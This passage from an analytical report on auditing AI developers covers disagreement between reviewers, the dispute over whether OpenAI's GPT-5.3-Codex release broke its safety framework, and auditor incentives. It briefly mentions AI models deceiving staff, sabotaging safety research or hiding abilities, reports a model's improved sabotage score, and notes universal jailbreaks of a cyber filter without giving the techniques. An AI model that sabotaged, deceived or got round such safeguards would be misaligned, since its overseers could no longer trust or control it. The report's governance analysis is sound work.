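The most direct measurement of disagreement comes from *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), in which several people separately judged the same 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional AI systems. The systems had uses such as credit scoring, exam supervision and emergency dispatch. A language model wrote the extracts, with instructions to make about a third compliant and to build breaches into the rest. Each extract dealt with one article of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management or human oversight.

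Six people with legal training, from law students to qualified lawyers, attended a training session on the Act before judging the extracts. Three of them read each extract and scored the probability that the system complied, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.65, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low to support strong conclusions.

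A good part of the disagreement arose because some judges were stricter than others. One judge's scores were 0.92 of a point too low and another's were 0.60 too high, so a system could score about a point and a half lower with the first judge than with the second. Excluding these two judges raises alpha to 0.79, closing nearly two-fifths of the gap to perfect agreement. This increase somewhat overstates the effect of strictness, because dropping the most extreme judges after seeing their scores almost always raises agreement. Marino and colleagues therefore kept both judges in their main results.

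The judges disagreed most when rating a credit-scoring system against the article on risk management. One gave it 1 and the other two gave it 5. The judges could mark an extract as difficult but rarely did, so reviewers may be poor at recognising which of their findings a colleague would dispute.

Some of the disagreement came from the Act itself. When Marino and colleagues did the work in 2025, courts had not yet interpreted it, and the technical standards that will spell out its requirements were unfinished. Agreement should improve as guidance accumulates. But these judges worked from a single short text. In a real audit, they would also have to decide which documents to request and which employees to believe, and they could disagree on each of those decisions too.

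Marino and colleagues then gave the same task to ten language models and compared each model's scores with the median human score. Agreement, measured by quadratically weighted kappa, ranged from 0.62 for OpenAI's o3 mini to 0.86 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's scores were within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 extracts. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested.

These figures do not show that language models judge compliance better than lawyers. Alpha compares individual lawyers' scores with one another, while the models' scores were compared with the median, which is steadier than any one person's scores. The median can also hide a serious objection. In the credit-scoring case the median was 5, so a model that agreed with the dissenting lawyer would have looked badly wrong.

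Some models were also too generous. o3 mini scored above the human median on 54% of extracts and below it on only 2%, so an auditor who relied on it would pass systems that the lawyers doubted. Prompting GPT-4o to be harsh made it less generous but also less accurate on the other measures. For now, language models look more useful as extra reviewers whose disagreements prompt a second look than as replacements for human reviewers.

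### What GPT-5.3-Codex's release required

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI published the system card (a safety report) for GPT-5.3-Codex, a new coding model. The model was the first that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating that framework and therefore California's SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks.

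The dispute is about safeguards against misalignment, which here means a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, for instance by deceiving staff, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The two sides read the framework differently:

- **The Midas Project's reading.** A High rating for cybersecurity is enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI gave the model that rating and released it without them, so it broke its framework.
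- **OpenAI's reading.** The framework requires the safeguards only when a High rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI judged that the model lacked this ability, so it owed no such safeguards.

In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI concedes that the existing wording is "ambiguous" and that a reader could think the safeguards apply to any internal use of a High model. It promises to state the intended meaning more clearly in future versions. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him (Nolan, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026).

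An earlier online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, took the stricter view. It said that a High cybersecurity rating would "probably" require misalignment safeguards, at least for large-scale internal use. This is useful evidence because its author was not taking sides in the later dispute. The stricter reading seems to have come naturally to an attentive outsider, but the "probably" supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear.

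The finding depends almost entirely on how the reviewer reads the clause. OpenAI was already monitoring its staff's use of the model, but only after the fact, so it could not stop harm in progress. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that such monitoring would not be adequate for the report in which it shows that its safeguards are sufficient. It is hard to see how OpenAI complied under the stricter reading, but OpenAI read the clause as not applying to this model.

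The stricter reading looks somewhat better supported. OpenAI had noticed the problem by the time it released the model, and SB 53 would have let it amend the framework if it published the change and a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, similarly said that the law lets a company change its plan but not violate it. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

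### When reviewers agree on the meaning

Reviewers who agreed on what the clause means could still disagree about the facts, the burden of proof, the severity of a breach and the underlying risk. The same system card contains grounds for disagreement on all four.

Two careful auditors could disagree about the facts because they weigh the evidence differently. Under OpenAI's reading, an auditor would have to establish whether GPT-5.3-Codex could work alone for long periods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours, and the system card describes one set of results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges when Irregular, a security company, tested it on multi-stage attacks, and OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that it did not have the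 ability.

**The burden of proof.** OpenAI admits that it has no robust test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes. With evidence this weak, the finding may depend on who has to prove what. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI cannot definitively show that the model lacks the ability. OpenAI probably fails if it has to show that, but probably passes if a critic has to show that the model has the ability.

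OpenAI applied different rules to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive proof, because it could not rule that level out. For autonomy, it went without the safeguards because it had no evidence that the model had the ability. This difference is partly justified, because the model had passed every threshold in OpenAI's cyber tests, while OpenAI says it did not see the ability in the substitute tests for autonomy. Even so, an auditor who applied the "cannot rule it out" rule to autonomy could reach the opposite finding from the same evidence.

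New York's hiring law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" an employer's own judgment, so whether it applies depends on how heavily the employer weighs the tool's output. If a reviewer finds no bias audit on a company's website, they can't tell whether the company broke the law or relies on its tool too little to be covered, unless the company has to explain. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, advises policymakers to consider carefully how much discretion they leave to the companies they regulate.

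If OpenAI did break the clause, auditors would have to grade the severity of the breach. Apollo Research tested a nearly final version of the model and found that it was better at sabotage than its predecessors, scoring 0.88 out of 1 against 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but that it rarely acted deceptively. Auditors who grade by the likelihood of harm might call the missing safeguards a minor nonconformity, while those who grade by how bad the harm could be might call them a major one.

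Finer grading scales create more disagreement between reviewers. Although SaferAI gave its scorers a checklist for each criterion, Stelling and colleagues concede that the distinction between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always clear.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company does not deploy a High model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Two auditors could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether the risks had been minimized sufficiently. Before the release, testers spent 1,375 hours trying to get past the filter that blocks dangerous cyber requests and found six universal jailbreaks, techniques that defeat a safeguard across many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. It worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts per request.

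OpenAI argued that the remaining risk was low enough because jailbreaks are hard to discover, its monitoring can still catch people who use them, and it can quickly fix any that become public. An auditor who expects most attackers to be impatient amateurs might agree. Another who worries about a hostile government with a large budget might regard ten hours of expert work as almost no obstacle. They disagree about which attackers to expect and what losses are acceptable, and rereading the clause won't resolve that.

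### What better drafting would fix

| Cause of disagreement | Example | Would better drafting remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the clause | Does a High cyber rating alone require the safeguards? | Mostly |
| Burden of proof | Must OpenAI show that the model lacks autonomy? | Almost entirely |
| Severity | Is a missing safeguard minor or major? | Partly |
| Facts | Can the model work alone for days? | Only a little |
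| Underlying risk | Is a jailbreak that takes ten hours acceptable? | No, though drafters can settle it in advance |

OpenAI could have prevented the argument over what its framework means by stating in one sentence whether the safeguards apply to every model with a High cybersecurity rating or only to those that also have long-range autonomy. An auditor would then have known what to check. More precise drafting would make such disputes rarer, but companies have little incentive to do it, and some disputes would remain because no drafter can foresee every case.

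Clarifying a clause can also replace a disagreement about wording with one that is harder to settle. The version OpenAI says it intended depends on a model ability that OpenAI cannot yet measure well, so auditors would disagree about whether the model has that ability instead of what the text means. The stricter version is much easier to audit because it depends only on a rating that OpenAI has already assigned and published, although it might require safeguards for some models that don't need them. Before adopting a clause, drafters should check that someone can measure the condition that triggers it.

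Uncertainty about who has the burden of proof is the easiest cause of disagreement to remove, but drafters seem to neglect it. A framework could commit the company to treating a model as having long-range autonomy unless a named test rules it out. New York could require every employer that uses a hiring tool to post either a bias audit or a short explanation of why the law does not apply. Companies that must prove a negative will sometimes install safeguards or do paperwork unnecessarily. That is usually justified for abilities that could lead to a catastrophe, but for a minor breach such as late minutes, the accuser should have to prove it.

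Definitions and worked examples help reviewers agree on severity, but they don't remove all disagreement. OpenAI asked outside testers to find dangerous material that its filter had missed. Expert labellers checked the testers' 279 reports against OpenAI's policy, and 132 counted as genuine misses. Some of the others may have been simple mistakes, but the system card also says that experts can disagree about borderline cases even when they share definitions, and that training reduces this disagreement without eliminating it.

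Better drafting does less to reduce disagreements about facts. A clause can give reviewers better evidence by requiring a company to keep dated records or run a particular test, but it can't make them read that evidence carefully. New York's department already had a workbook and 32 sets of public documents, but its reviewers didn't use the workbook. More staff time and technical help would probably have improved their accuracy more than a better-written law.

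Reviewers would also differ in strictness even if the standard were reworded. The lawyers who judged the AI Act extracts had the same articles and the same training session, but one still tended to be strict and another lenient.

Disagreements about risk are the hardest to remove. OpenAI could replace "sufficiently minimized" with a number, for example by promising not to release a High model if expert testers can find a universal jailbreak in under 100 hours. Auditors would then agree that a ten-hour jailbreak breaks the rule. But people who disagree about how much danger to accept would also disagree about the 100 hours, and the drafters would have to choose between them. Having that argument in public before a release is better than leaving each auditor to settle it privately afterwards. If the number were set too low, though, every auditor could agree that a model complies when it is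 still too dangerous to release.

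## How disagreements between reviewers are settled

Even a well-drafted standard leaves some findings in dispute, and the auditors still have to report a result. Suppose three auditors are checking a clause that requires an "adequate" test of a safety filter before release. The developer tested the filter on 200 prompts. Two auditors think that was enough, but the third objects that all 200 were in English. They could talk until they agree, let one person decide, average their grades, or record the disagreement in the report.

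### Discussion until everyone agrees

Discussion takes little effort, and it works well when one auditor knows something the others don't. That auditor may know, for example, that the developer tested other languages in a separate exercise, or may have noticed a gap that the other two missed. But an auditor may also give way because a colleague is more senior or because they want to finish for the week, and readers of the published finding won't be able to tell. The team might also settle on wording such as "broadly adequate, with room to widen coverage", which all three can sign but which gives the developer very little information.

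Auditors can guard against this by writing down their own findings before they talk. Food safety inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding King County did so in an experiment that began in 2014, which the Stanford law professor Daniel Ho describes in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). The health department randomly assigned half its inspectors to peer review. For 16 weeks, they spent one day a week visiting premises with a randomly chosen colleague. The two took turns leading the inspection, scored violations separately and then discussed their differences. The group also met weekly to work through the parts of the health code that had caused the most confusion. The other half carried on as before.

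*Making Street-Level Bureaucracy Work* (Ho and Elias, 2019) reports that pairs of inspectors looking at the same kitchen cited major items of the code differently in 60% of inspections. Inspectors can agree on nearly every item and still produce a figure this high. If two inspectors agree on each of 30 items 97% of the time, and their differences are independent, they will still differ somewhere in about 60% of visits. At that rate, two auditors checking a hundred clauses should expect to disagree about something in almost every audit.

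Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that staff in both groups carried out alone. Peer review caused inspectors to record 17 to 19% more violations. Most of the increase came from inspectors who had been reluctant to cite anything, so the gap between strict and lenient inspectors narrowed. Ho and Elias report that substantial differences remained, but the department was pleased enough to extend peer review to all its food inspectors.

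The experiment is good evidence that comparing notes makes reviewers more consistent in their later work. It is weaker evidence that a pair's agreed finding is correct, because nobody had an independent record of the true violations, and some of the extra citations may have been mistakes. The experiment also combined joint visits with weekly training, so we can't tell how much each contributed. An audit firm could copy the method fairly cheaply by having two auditors separately assess the same ten clauses at the start of each audit and then compare notes.

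### Letting one person decide

A lead auditor can hear both sides and decide. This is quick, and everyone knows who is responsible for the finding, but one person's strictness or leniency can determine the whole report. Consultation helps somewhat. In the 1960s, federal judges in Detroit, Chicago and Brooklyn met weekly to confer about sentences. Ho reports that, according to one of the Detroit judges, the meetings affected about a third of the decisions.

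At certification firms, the people who make the final decision to grant or refuse a certificate must be different from those who carried out the audit. European Accreditation, an association of national accreditation bodies, quotes this rule in *Question 34.4 Conflicts of Interest* (2017) from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for firms that certify management systems. It describes the same separation for decisions about accrediting the certification firms themselves.

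An outsider hasn't spent weeks with the company's staff and has no earlier finding to defend. But the outsider mostly sees what the auditors put in the file. If the third auditor's objection about languages isn't in the file, the outsider will probably approve the finding without knowing that anyone disputed it. The auditors should therefore send their disagreements along with their conclusions.

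Someone outside the team may still not be impartial. European Accreditation considered a sales agent who earns €100 for signing up a client and another €500 if the client keeps its certificate. It concluded that the agent could not work on that client's certification because of the payment, even though no clause specifically bars salespeople from making certification decisions.

A firm can also have a second senior auditor review the file before it issues the report. SaferAI did something similar when two further researchers checked its scores for consistency between companies. A reviewer who sees all the files can notice that the same wording earned one company 25% and another 50%. But a reviewer who reads a colleague's reasoning before forming a view may be too easily persuaded by it. Having the second auditor assess a few clauses without seeing the first auditor's findings would reduce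 this problem, but would take some extra work.

### Averaging in the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute published in July 2026, settles disagreements by averaging the experts' grades. Seven experts in AI research and governance graded nine companies. The Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence for the experts on 37 indicators until 3 June 2026. The evidence came from company documents, test results, news reports and a 35-question survey that five of the companies answered. For the section on safety frameworks, the Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but the experts did the scoring.

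The indicators fall into six domains. The experts gave each company a letter grade in the domains that matched their expertise, judging it against a fixed scale instead of ranking it against the others. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged the experts' grades in each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F zero, and a plus or minus changes the value by about 0.3.

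| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
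| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

With averaging, nobody has to give way and no single expert can dominate. If all seven experts grade a domain and one lowers a C to an F, the average falls by only 0.29, about one step on the scale.

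The disadvantage of averaging is that very different sets of grades can produce almost the same result. Four Bs and three Fs average 1.71, and seven C−s average 1.70, so both come out at about a C−. In the first case, three experts think the company has failed completely and four think it is doing well, so the company urgently needs to find out what the three saw. In the second, all seven think its work is mediocre. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether Meta's C− for its safety framework reflects agreement or a split.

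The experts choose their own weights, so two of them can agree on every fact and still give different grades. The ten indicators in the information-sharing domain include whether the company answered the Institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. An expert who opposes such a ban could ignore the second indicator, while another could weight it heavily. The Institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts this freedom and keeping their grades consistent.

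The final average gives indicators weights that no expert chose. Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If the experts weighted indicators evenly within each domain, each of the four indicators on existential safety would count two and a half times as much as each of the ten on information sharing.

Small differences in grading can also change the overall letter grade. The Institute's tables list OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C, but the accompanying text lists it as a C+. The tables appear to be right, since a C+ starts at 2.3, which would mean OpenAI has slipped from the C+ it received in the previous edition. Even if all seven experts graded every domain, raising three or four of the 42 grades by one step would have kept OpenAI at a C+, so the numerical score is a better guide than the letter.

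The Institute quotes the experts' written comments without names, and these show some of the disagreement that averaging hides. On governance, some experts found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies received an F. The comments show that the experts disagreed about how to treat missing evidence, but not how many held each view.

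### What readers can check

SaferAI's published reasoning and suggested improvements run to more than 100,000 words, or about 130 words per score, so a reader can dispute the reasons for a score of 25%. But because Stelling and colleagues revised their scores until few disagreements were left, the reader can't see whether one researcher originally wanted to give 75%, or why that researcher changed position.

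Readers of the AI Safety Index can inspect the evidence and see who was on the panel, but they can't see how any one expert got from the evidence to a grade. SaferAI's approach is more useful to a company that wants to fix a problem or contest a score. With little extra effort, both organisations could also show how far apart their reviewers were. SaferAI could have two researchers score each criterion separately and publish both scores, and the Institute could publish its experts' grades without names. Readers might guess which of the seven experts gave which grade, but that risk seems modest compared with hiding a split between B and F.

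### Publishing the dissent

Auditors can also publish the majority's finding together with a dissent, as appeal courts often do. In the example, the report would record that the developer met the clause, and add that one auditor disagreed because all the prompts were in English. The developer could then test the filter in other languages, and next year's auditors could check whether the dissenter's concern was justified.

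A published dissent makes it easier to put pressure on the auditor who wrote it, and the company may try to keep that person off the next audit. Leaving out the name helps, although in a team of three the author would still be fairly easy to guess. Too many dissents would also make a report hard to use. A sensible rule is to publish a dissent only if it would change the finding on a clause or the grade of a nonconformity, and to state that the majority's finding stands until someone overturns it.

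### Appeals and official interpretations

A company that thinks the auditors are wrong can appeal to someone else to overturn the finding, a process covered by ISO/IEC 17021-1. An appeal gives someone new time to look at the evidence after the audit, but usually only the company has a reason to bring one. Since a company will keep quiet when it is wrongly passed, appeals will tend to correct findings that are too harsh but not those that are too lenient. Letting a regulator or a dissenting auditor appeal too would make the process more balanced.

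Appeals can also be inconsistent. Administrative judges in the United States review state agencies' decisions on disability benefits. Ho cites research in which some judges reversed the agency only about 10% of the time and others more than 90%. Public pressure may also affect the outcome. In 2010, a New York health inspector cited a cocktail bar because she thought its menu gave too little warning about raw egg whites, and the health department overruled her after an outcry. She may have been wrong about the code, but inspectors who saw this happen might hesitate to cite another popular bar.

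The owner of a standard can settle a dispute for all auditors at once by issuing a binding interpretation. This is the best way to deal with a recurring question. European Accreditation's committee on certification also answers questions from accreditation bodies, but the organisation's *EA/CC FAQs* (2018) warns that these answers are a consensus view and "should not be used as official guidance".

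European Accreditation's *FAQ EA Certification Committee* (2014) includes a question from an accreditation body whose staff disagreed about whether a document with extra requirements for certifying hospitals should be mandatory. The committee replied that extra demands on hospitals could form a separate scheme alongside ordinary certification, but that an accreditation body could not hold certification firms to a "normal" and a "plus" version of the same rules. Even if such an answer isn't binding, it can help other accreditation bodies avoid the same disagreement.

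Binding interpretations work badly for AI safety frameworks because the company under audit owns the standard. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI both wrote the clause and explained what it had meant. If auditors had to accept such explanations, a company could win any argument about wording. A company's interpretation should therefore apply only to what the company does after publishing it. For anything earlier, auditors should ask how a careful outsider would have understood the text at the time.

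### When the company disagrees with the auditors

A company under audit should have a chance to correct factual errors, because it knows its own records better than the auditors do. *Auditee management approaches and their impact on audit outcomes*, from the Chartered Quality Institute, makes the auditor responsible for proving a nonconformity. The auditor should record the finding, the requirement, the evidence, and the reason for calling the failure minor or major, so that the company can say which of these it disputes.

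The closing meeting is usually the company's first chance to object. In its guidance on internal audits, New Zealand's transport agency, NZTA, tells auditors to use this meeting to correct factual mistakes and to be open to the possibility that they have made some. The Auditor's *Conducting the Audit Closing Meeting* adds that the lead auditor may agree to consider new evidence afterwards. The company's managers should acknowledge the findings, but this doesn't mean they agree with them, and they can still ask the auditing organisation to amend or withdraw a finding. The report should record any disagreement the two sides can't resolve.

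A developer checking a draft report for factual errors may also press the auditors to change their conclusions. Suppose the draft says that the developer's test of its filter was inadequate because it used only 200 prompts, all in English. The developer shows that it used 240, and the auditors correct the number. The developer then asks them to replace "inadequate" with "could be broader". This would change the conclusion, and the 40 extra prompts don't justify that if they were also in English. The developer next asks the auditors to delete the sentence because it would tell attackers which languages to try. This may be a legitimate concern, but the auditors can keep the finding without naming the language tested.

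In The Auditor's *Audit Negotiations*, an auditor describes reaching "an impasse of audit outcomes that required a negotiation". Auditors can reasonably negotiate a company's deadline for fixing a problem, but negotiating whether the problem exists is dangerous because the outcome may depend on who bargains better or how much the auditor wants to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues note that public information about tests of AI models rarely reveals whether anyone softened or withheld negative findings.

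Reviewers can become more lenient even if nobody asks them to. After King County began requiring restaurants to display ratings based on inspections, its inspectors cited fewer critical violations. But a separate team of inspectors, who gave no reports to the restaurants, found that the ratings had no appreciable effect on the underlying risks. Ho and Elias conclude that the ratings probably made the county's inspectors less strict. Auditors of AI developers could well react similarly if a bad finding might delay a major release.

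A few rules would help auditors resist pressure from the company they are auditing. The company should comment in writing by a fixed date and attach evidence for every factual correction. The auditors should log each change between the draft and the final report, with the reason for it, and give the log to whoever commissioned the audit. If the company commissioned it, the log should also go to a regulator or an independent board committee. The company should be able to publish its reply next to the findings, so it has less reason to fight over the auditors' wording. Until the report is final, the company should not learn how individual auditors voted, because it could then concentrate on persuading the one who was wavering.

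### Consensus when the risk is disputed

Auditors should usually try to reach consensus on questions of fact. If they disagree about whether a test took place, one of them is wrong, and another document or interview may show which. But no document will resolve a disagreement about how much risk is acceptable. If the auditors talk until one gives in, readers will think the question is more settled than it is.

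Averaging can be just as misleading. Suppose seven reviewers estimate the chance that a model's release will lead to a catastrophe within a year. Six say 0.1% and one says 10%. The mean is about 1.5%, which none of them believes, and the median is 0.1%, which would be the same without the dissenter. A regulator would learn more from all seven estimates and the reasons for them. The dissenter may have noticed a way to misuse the model that the others missed, or may simply be pessimistic about every model.

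Publishing dissent has drawbacks here too. The company can quote the six and its critics can quote the seventh, so both can claim support from the same audit. And even a report that publishes every individual grade can't reveal a view that nobody on the panel holds. The AI Safety Index gives no company more than a D+ for existential safety, but its panel includes David Krueger, who initiated a well-known public statement on AI risk, and Sneha Revanur, who runs the advocacy group Encode. Experts who worry less about extreme risks might have graded more generously, though that doesn't make the panel's grades wrong.

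When reviewers disagree about risk, reporting the disagreement is better than forcing a consensus, as long as someone has decided before the audit begins what should happen if they split. A standard could, for example, require a company to do further tests if two of seven reviewers consider the risk unacceptable, and to delay the release if four do. These thresholds determine how cautious the system is, so the regulator or the drafters of the standard should choose them.

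## Who pays the auditors and who supervises them

The Illinois law lets a developer pay the auditor who checks its compliance. The fee can't depend on the result, but a developer that dislikes one year's report can presumably hire someone else for the next. The developer also controls what the auditor sees. Brundage and colleagues warn that outside assessors may avoid findings that could lead to them losing access to future models. An auditor about to record a major nonconformity therefore knows that the company can withhold both future fees and access.

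### How choice favours the lenient auditor

Letting a company choose its auditor can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose five competent auditors differ in strictness, and each has an independent 30% chance of passing a borderline company. The company has a 30% chance of passing if it is assigned one of them at random, but a chance of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, if it can sound out all five and hire the most favourable. The auditor it hires sincerely believes the company deserves to pass, so an investigation of that auditor would find nothing wrong.

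A company can find out which auditors are lenient by reading past reports, asking other clients, or putting a disputed clause to several bidders and comparing their answers. Over time, the lenient firms win more clients and train more staff to be lenient, while the strict firms lose business or become less strict. Auditors might even agree with each other more often, because the strict ones would have left the market.

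Reputation limits this to some extent, since customers and investors may stop trusting an audit firm that passes everyone. But they may not find out which firm that is until there is a public failure.

### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more truthful audits comes from factories in India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year randomised trial they ran with the pollution regulator in the state of Gujarat.

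Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for a false report. But plants reported paying an average of only 24,000 rupees (about $480) per audit, while an audit of a typical textile plant should have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

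The trial covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly selected about half for a new system in 2009 and 2010, while the rest went on hiring their own auditors. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, averaging 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits backchecks.
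- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for suspended particles, a common air pollutant, but 59% of the colleges' readings were over it. The auditors' figures clustered suspiciously just under the limit.

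| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How far auditors overstated the share of readings within the limit, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain that difference.

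Plants under the new system also polluted less than those under the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The improvement came mainly from lower water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's penalties, which were severe mainly for extreme readings. Closure warnings and orders to cut off utilities made up over 70% of the regulator's actions when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but under 10% when it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

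The researchers tested all the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped under the new system just as accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. Each change probably depended on the others. Without backchecks, an auditor who got a higher fee could keep the money without reporting more accurately, and backchecks alone would have let plants look for a lenient auditor. The researchers estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

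### From factories to AI developers

Illinois requires competent auditors, bans financial interests between auditor and client, and forbids fees that depend on the result. These safeguards are closer to the old rules that failed in Gujarat than to the ones the researchers added there, which should worry anyone who relies on the Illinois audit. Auditors of AI companies may be more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, and may care more about their reputations, but under the law they have a similar reason to please the client.

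The backchecks are harder to copy, because two auditors can honestly disagree about whether a safety test was adequate, while two laboratories that sample the same drain should get similar numbers. If an auditor's pay depended on agreeing with a second auditor, the first would have a reason to guess the conventional answer instead of reporting an unusual danger. Backchecks would work well for clauses about dates, logs and access, and poorly for clauses that call for judgment.

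Gujarat also had more than 30 audit firms and hundreds of plants. If a dozen AI developers each had one audit a year, repeating 20% of the audits would give only two or three repeats, too few to rate any auditor. A supervisor could instead recheck a random fifth of the clauses in every audit. Twelve audits of 100 clauses each would then produce 240 rechecked findings a year.

The effect on behaviour might be smaller too. In the year before the trial, Gujarat's regulator had utilities disconnected at about 10% of the plants. A developer that expects a fine of at most $1 million may change little when an honest auditor exposes it, although the European Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is closer in severity to disconnecting a plant's utilities. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues caution that the people doing the backchecks might eventually have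 colluded with the auditors.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues find little evidence about which way of paying auditors would suit frontier AI, so they don't recommend one. They ask for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. Most of the options below come from their paper, and each has a weakness.

| Who pays | Advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company | It has the money | The auditor wants the company to rehire it |
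| All developers, through a levy | No single company controls the fee | Developers may jointly press for cheap, shallow audits |
| Government | The auditor has no commercial client to please | Politicians can cut the budget or apply pressure |
| Insurers | They lose money if an auditor misses a danger they cover | They may exclude catastrophes from their policies |
| Business customers | They rely on the results | They care mostly about the products they buy |
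| Charitable donors | They usually sell nothing to developers | They can withdraw, and may have strong views on AI |

A levy looks the most practical. Auditing twelve developers once a year at $1 million each would cost $12 million, and each developer's share would be at most 0.2% of revenue for a company subject to the American laws' heaviest duties. But a levy does little good if each company still picks its own auditor, so whoever runs the fund should also assign the auditors.

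Random assignment also has drawbacks. It could send a firm with no biologist to examine biological weapons tests, so the fund would have to draw from firms qualified for the job, and there may be only two or three. An auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year where learning about the client is expensive. A single, non-renewable three-year term would give the auditor time to learn and no reason to seek another contract from the same company.

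Compulsory rotation requires a company to change auditors every few years. This keeps auditors from growing too close to their clients and gives a new firm the chance to find what the old one missed, but it also loses what the old firm learned. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation isn't enough when the client chooses the successor. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors, but Congress left it out of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, its 2002 reform of company auditing.

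Limits on how much an auditor may earn from one client are hard to apply in an industry with so few developers. Other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. Under a 10% limit, a firm would need at least ten clients, so twelve developers could support only one firm that audited nobody else. Brundage and colleagues suggest a higher limit, or having auditors take on other kinds of work. That work shouldn't include consulting for the developers they audit, because it would make the auditors more dependent on them.

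Cooling-off periods stop people from moving directly between a developer and its auditor. Without one, an auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a personal reason to judge it leniently. But Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised evaluators probably employ only a few hundred full-time staff on frontier AI, and a long wait would exclude some of the best candidates. They suggest that former employees could do narrow technical tasks while someone without recent ties leads the audit. They also think lead auditors should own no shares in the developer and other team members should disclose any they hold.

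### An auditor of auditors

Accreditation checks an auditor's competence at the start. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, with further endorsements in subjects such as biosecurity. They also want to train academics, who often already have the technical skills. Exams and fees could keep out small evaluators who know AI well, while large accounting firms would manage both easily. Accreditation also provides little evidence of whether a firm has recently been lenient with a client.

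Brundage and colleagues want a body to supervise AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the Sarbanes–Oxley Act created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. That board sets standards for the auditors of American public companies, inspects their work and can bar them from practising. The AI version would be a nonprofit, so it could pay more than the civil service, but the government would approve its standards. It could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first, and it could fine or expel an audit firm for poor work.

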